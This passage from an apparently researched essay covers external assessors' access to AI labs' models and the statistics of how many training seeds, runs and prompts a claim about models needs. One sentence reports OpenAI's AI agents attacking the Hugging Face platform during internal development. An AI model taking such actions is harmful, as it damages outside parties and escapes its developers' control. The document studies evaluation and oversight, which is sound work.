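| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's tests of alignment | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | "Model internals" |

Only Goodfire's terms clearly describe white-box work. They cover analysing a model's internals, which normally means reading its activations, but they do not specify whether Goodfire can also change the activations or copy the weights. METR's terms cover *sampling* from checkpoints. Although a checkpoint is a set of weights, sampling from it requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists no terms that mention weights or activations.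 At Anthropic, METR's "employee-like access" could include both, but it is unclear from the description of METR's laptops and internal tools whether it does.

The arrangements are also limited in time. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

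Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

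These complaints concern people and documents more than activations, and there is a good argument for that priority. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Tests of the final checkpoint, even with full access to it, could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. The auditing experiments also suggest that being able to control the input format and fine-tune the model may help an assessor at least as much as being able to read its activations.

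Outsiders may still be unable to check an assessor's conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question that doesn't depend on models' internals. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

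## How many networks and seeds a claim needs

Most of the findings described so far come from one network or from several versions of one network. For some purposes that is enough. An assessor checking whether a company's upcoming model will help users make weapons needs to study only that model. But a company that wants to know whether its training method reliably produces safe models has to train more than one, because the same method with a different seed gives different weights and perhaps different behaviour.

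### What the claim covers

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a particular trained network from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data, the loss and the way of choosing initial weights. Researchers usually test the network but describe their result as if it held for the procedure. Whether they can generalise in this way depends on the *unit of replication*, which is what they must repeat independently to do so.

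| Claim about | Example | What researchers must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One network | GPT-2 small uses these five heads to copy words | Prompts |
| One training recipe | Fine-tuning this model on bad medical advice makes it misaligned | Training runs with different seeds |
| One architecture | Transformers develop heads that copy earlier text | Training runs that also vary the data, size and settings |
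| Networks in general | Networks trained on similar data represent it in similar ways | Training runs that also vary the architecture |

The number of training runs a claim needs depends on how strong the claim is. One clear case is enough to show that a training method *can* produce a misaligned model. Estimating how often it does so takes many runs, and showing that it almost never does takes many more.

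### Prompts, fine-tunes and checkpoints are not separate runs

Suppose a network answers 800 of 1,000 prompts correctly. That gives a precise estimate of the network's own accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But all 1,000 answers come from the same weights, so they amount to a sample of one for a claim about the training recipe. If the seed happened to produce an unusually good network, its accuracy would be unusually high on these prompts and on another 1,000 like them.

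Fine-tuned versions of one base model have a similar problem, because they all inherit whatever was peculiar about the original training run. Let σ_pre be the standard deviation of a score between pretraining runs, and σ_ft the standard deviation between fine-tunes of the same base. With B base models and F fine-tunes of each, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_pre²/B + σ_ft²/(BF)).

If σ_pre is 8 points and σ_ft is 6, then 100 fine-tunes of one base model give a standard error of √(64 + 0.36), or about 8.0 points. Ten base models with one fine-tune each give √(6.4 + 3.6), or about 3.2 points. The second design gives a much more precise estimate for the recipe as a whole, with a tenth as many fine-tuned networks. The auditing studies with 56 and 720 models each used versions of a single base model, so their large samples make the results more reliable for that base model but provide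 little evidence about others.

Checkpoints from one training run share a history, so they are not independent samples. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released about 7,000 checkpoints of small language models from 50 training runs. For most questions about the effect of the seed, the sample size is at most 50.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studied how fine-tuning changes which features of Qwen3-1.7B are active together. It listed the 10,000 strongest links between features in each network and defined the distance between two networks as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their lists. Fine-tuned networks were 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model. Fine-tuned networks that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, more than half as far. A researcher who compared the base model with a single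 fine-tuned network would attribute the whole difference to the fine-tuning recipe, although many of the changes would not recur in a run with another seed.

Four fine-tuning runs form six pairs, and the two networks in every pair were closer to each other than any of the four was to the base. The six distances are not independent, because each run appears in three of them. If fine-tuning changed the network no more than a change of seed does, the base would be just one of five similar networks, and each of the five would be equally likely to be the one farthest from the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest p-value k runs can guarantee is therefore 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With four runs that is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs.

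Comparing two recipes gave a stronger result from the same number of runs. Four other runs used DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, for the same number of steps. All four of these networks were closer to the base than any of the first four. If the recipes were interchangeable, the probability that two groups of four would not overlap is at most 2 × 4! × 4!/8! = 1/35, or about 0.03.

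### When every run agrees

Researchers often train three networks, find the same mechanism in all three and conclude that the recipe produces it. Suppose that a share q of all possible runs lacks the mechanism. The probability that n independent runs all have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

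| Runs, all with the mechanism | Share of runs that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Finding the mechanism in three runs out of three is therefore good evidence that it appears in more than about a third of runs, but poor evidence that it nearly always appears. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the method for detecting the mechanism never makes a mistake.

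Rare failures take even more runs to detect. If a training recipe produces a dangerous model in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing at least one in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With ten runs, the chance is less than 10%, and it takes 299 runs to reach 95%. Researchers have trained hundreds of networks to do arithmetic, so they can detect failures this rare, but nobody will train a large language model 299 times to measure how often the recipe produces a dangerous one.

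### Seeds and prompts in an average

Many claims concern an average, such as how much a training method improves accuracy. The average can be off because of the particular seeds or because of the particular prompts. A standard model for separating these sources treats the score of the network with seed s on prompt p as

y = μ + a_s + b_p + (ab)_sp + e.

Here μ is the overall average, a_s is how much better or worse than average this seed's network is, and b_p is how easy or hard the prompt is for every network. The *interaction* (ab)_sp covers prompts that suit one network more than another. The last term, e, is the noise that remains when the same network answers the same prompt again. With S seeds, P prompts and R repetitions, the variance of the average is

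σ_seed²/S + σ_prompt²/P + σ_interaction²/(SP) + σ_noise²/(SPR).

Suppose that the standard deviation is 10 points between seeds and 20 points between prompts, with no interaction or noise.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 seed, 1,000 prompts | √(100 + 0.4) = 10.0 |
| 10 seeds, the same 100 prompts for each | √(10 + 4) = 3.7 |
| 10 seeds, the same 1,000 prompts for each | √(10 + 0.4) = 3.2 |
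| 100 seeds, the same 100 prompts for each | √(1 + 4) = 2.2 |

The first two designs both require 1,000 answers, but the second is far more precise. A researcher with one seed also can't tell that their estimate is imprecise. From the variation between prompts, they would calculate a standard error of √0.4, or about 0.6 points. This is right for a claim about that one network but about 16 times too small for a claim about the recipe.

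Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. Among other things, they measured gender bias in how each network decided whom a pronoun refers to. They correlated the network's bias for 60 occupations with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so a researcher with one network could have reported almost no bias or a great deal.

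They then trained each network further on text with the pronouns swapped. Some of the treated networks were still more biased than some of the untreated ones. But comparing each treated network with the untreated one from the same seed removed most of the variation between seeds, and showed that bias fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

Next they tested whether it would help to use the swapped text from the start of pretraining. They trained 25 new networks, which were not paired with earlier ones and were less biased by 0.064 on average. They then tested this difference by bootstrap resampling. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, which would have suggested a clear improvement, but it was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both.

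### More seeds or more tests?

The best way to use a limited budget depends on which source of variation is largest. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured this for two designs of small network that had to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world. One design, an LSTM, has a memory, and the other does not. Over 30 seeds, the LSTM's success rate was 25 percentage points higher on average. It was higher on 29 seeds and tied on the remaining one.

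To find a true difference of δ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ²

pairs of networks with the same seed, where V is the variance of the difference between pairs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of seeds. In this task a difference of 20 points takes 3 seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. Testing each network three times instead of once lowers the last figure only to 36, because most of the variation is between the networks themselves.

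Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each network had learned the task. About 76% of the variation in this verdict came from the randomness of the test, and repeating the test with the same weights changed the verdict for 8 of 30 LSTMs. Finding a 10-point difference in the share of networks that learn the task would take 93 seeds with one test each, or 46 with three tests each. A claim about grids outside the test set is limited by the number of grids tested. Estimating the LSTM's advantage to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the 64 grids in the test but 178 for new grids, so it would be sensible to use more grids.

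Thirty seeds made it nearly certain that the LSTM was better, but did not show why. The task has a time limit, and the LSTM had mostly been using its memory to track how many steps had passed, rather than to remember what it had seen, as one might assume. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca gave the step count to a memory-free network of the same size, and it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM. Running more seeds does not correct a misinterpretation if every run shares the feature that caused it.

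### How much do training runs differ?

Networks trained in nearly the same way can score alike on one test and very differently on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained BERT, so the experiment does not measure variation from pretraining.

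Image networks show a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, mostly because the number of test pictures was limited. With unlimited similar pictures, the standard deviation would have been about 0.03 points. Networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their lead on the first half had mostly been luck.

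For networks trained on photographs, however, the real variation between seeds was more than seven times as large on sketches as on photographs. This is a problem for alignment research, where an important concern is how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. Agreement between seeds on ordinary tests is only weak evidence that they would agree in such situations.

More recently, van der Wal and colleagues studied pretraining, using ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was mostly stable, and average accuracy was similar across seeds. But the networks often differed on individual questions. On two sets of science questions, their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

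Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and unusual accuracy. If a fifth of all runs were like this, a study with three seeds would miss them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The true share is still uncertain after ten runs, since two outliers in ten are compatible with anything from about 3% to 56%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of these seeds at each size to follow the differences through training. They measured how far two networks' predictions for the next token, p and p′, were apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

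Σ p(token) log(p(token)/p′(token)),

which is 0 if the predictions are identical. At first all networks gave every token roughly the same probability. Between about steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use the context in its own way, although every one of them was getting better at prediction. After that the larger networks slowly became more alike again. The smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

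Predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the" varied least between seeds. Predictions for rare words differed more between seeds at the end of training than at the beginning. A claim about how a model handles an uncommon subject, such as a particular poison, may therefore need more seeds than a claim about its grammar.

### Failed replications and uninformative ones

Explanations of a network's insides can also depend on the seed, but mixed results need careful reading. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) tested detectors that flag unusual days in simulated records of office work. To check which features a detector uses, a researcher can remove them and compare the result with that of a control edit, which leaves them in place but is otherwise as similar to the removal as possible. Similarity can reasonably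 be measured in several ways, and Angdembay found that a small, deliberately chosen change in the measure could erase the difference between removal and control.

After finding this fragility in a detector based on Qwen2.5-3B, Angdembay retrained the detector with three more seeds, and the result held in one. The other two tests were inconclusive, because removing the features had a measurable effect on only 3 to 9 days of activity and the plan required at least 10 for a verdict. All four detectors were fine-tuned from the same base model. Detectors based on two other models did not reproduce the result, again mostly because the effects were too few or too small to test.

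One set of runs can also settle one question and leave another open. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes language models trained first on an artificial bracket language. In a check with three seeds, this training improved average performance by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The main experiments used a single run each because of the cost, and a single run could not have shown that the first result was stable and the second was not.

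### What has to match between two networks

Before claiming that a mechanism recurs in other networks, researchers need to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 3 in one network has no special relation to head 3 in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms could correspond.

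| Kind of match | What is alike in the two networks |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or geometric structure in the weights or activations |

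Trott treats the functional match as the minimum. The other four kinds of match make a claim more specific. A finding can generalise in one way but not another.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) describes six networks, each with 51 million weights and a different seed, that all learned to recall a secret code from earlier in a text. In one of them, removing four heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Each network used different heads for the task. The claim that a network needs a few heads to recall the code therefore generalises across these seeds, but a list of those heads applies to only one network.

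Xu looked for *induction heads* in larger models from several training projects, with up to 7 billion weights. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. A group of 3 to 6 such heads was necessary for this ability in every model tested. The models varied in architecture and training data, so the finding is broader than one from the same number of seeds of a single training setup, but the sample is still small for a claim about all transformers.

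Trott tested two of the other kinds of match on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every network, after about 1,000 training steps, though slightly earlier in larger ones. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in their growth across all seeds and sizes. Their position was less predictable, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so even the functional match is partly an assumption.

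### Moving a tool from one model to another

If two networks arrange their activations in similar ways, a tool built for one should work in the other after a suitable translation. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (November 2026) on 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They gave two models the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to transfer a *refusal direction*, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations.

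With the map fitted on ordinary questions, the imported direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting prompts raised this to 102%. Random directions had at most 1%. Tools for recognising correct answers and positive reviews also transferred well once the map was fitted on enough prompts of the relevant kind.

This is some of the best evidence that findings about one language model can apply to others, including much larger ones. But a map fitted only on mathematics problems carried over just 2% of the refusal effect, so researchers need to know which prompts are relevant, and they wouldn't know that for a hidden behaviour nobody has discovered.

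Eleven models make 110 ordered pairs. Armstrong and colleagues did not treat the pairs as independent, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling models, which made the intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs would have. Their five seeds determined the choice of prompts and control directions, so they do not add trained models. Models from the same family may also share data and methods, so the effective sample size could be closer to five than to eleven.

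*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares seeds more directly and reports that three training runs had very similar patterns of resemblance between their layers. Two networks could share that pattern and still use different components, as Xu's six networks did. Feature dictionaries can also differ between seeds, even when the language model is identical.

### Is generalising worth the trouble?

Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise even if programs could analyse each new model quickly, because they would need a way to describe how the thousands of resulting analyses resemble one another. Trott adds that predicting which models will share a mechanism is a good measure of how well people understand them. Generalising also matters for safety, because a company has to choose a training method before there is a model to analyse.

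The formulas above apply to runs drawn at random from one training recipe, but the models available for study are not a random sample. Companies and research groups trained them for their own purposes, with similar architectures and overlapping data. No formula gives the share of all language models that have a given mechanism, because nobody has defined that population or sampled it at random. Researchers can still vary the factors most likely to matter and report which ones changed the result.

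In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues add that averaging over seeds is a choice about what to explain. It treats the differences between runs as noise, although they can be the most interesting part. The paper cites work in which networks near the point of acquiring an ability fell into groups with different internal mechanisms, so an average over all of them might not describe any one network.

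### Models that developers train only once

Pretraining one of the largest models is so expensive that a developer usually does it once. One training run is enough for questions about that particular model, because every user of a deployed model gets the same weights and an assessor can learn about all the copies by testing one. The number and variety of prompts limit what the assessor can learn. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, the result is a new network, and the assessor needs to check whether the earlier findings still hold.

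When the question is about a training recipe, one good run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Developers can narrow this down by repeating the stages that take less compute. For example, they could run safety training ten times from the same pretrained model and see how often a problem recurs. They would learn how reliable the safety training is for that pretrained model, which is often what they most need to know, but not whether another pretraining run would have had the same problem.

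Smaller replicas are the main substitute for repeated pretraining. They predict loss well, and developers routinely use them for this before a large training run. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers have made much less progress predicting other properties, including biases and behaviour relevant to safety. They also cite a case in which early checkpoints of a large model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the large model would memorise.

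Experiments on small models can sometimes predict how changing the training data will affect larger ones. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as naming countries' capitals, and measured how much this delayed each skill. They expressed the delay as how much further a model's loss on the rest of its training text had to fall before the skill appeared. Delays in models with 60 million to 1 billion weights predicted the delays for six skills in 7-billion-weight models with an average error of 0.058 nats.

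The prediction drew on a large model as well as small ones, because Marosi and Antal applied the delay to the normal learning curve of a 7-billion-weight model. They also trained two seeds at that size, and the effect of withholding 70% of the training signal for capitals differed between them by 0.31 logits. Researchers can use small replicas to estimate the typical effect of a change in the training recipe, but not to determine how a particular large run turned out.

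Small models cannot show anything that appears only at scale. Both unstable runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest of its five sizes, so a study of the four smaller sizes would have missed them. Small open models showed no sign of the rhyme planning that researchers reported in Claude, and a model too weak to recognise that it is being tested cannot show how a stronger model would behave after recognising a test. Training replicas at several sizes helps, because a property that stays constant or changes smoothly across sizes is more reasonable to extrapolate than one measured at a single size. But public suites with many seeds still contain only small models. The largest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-weight model, but its developers never released the checkpoints.
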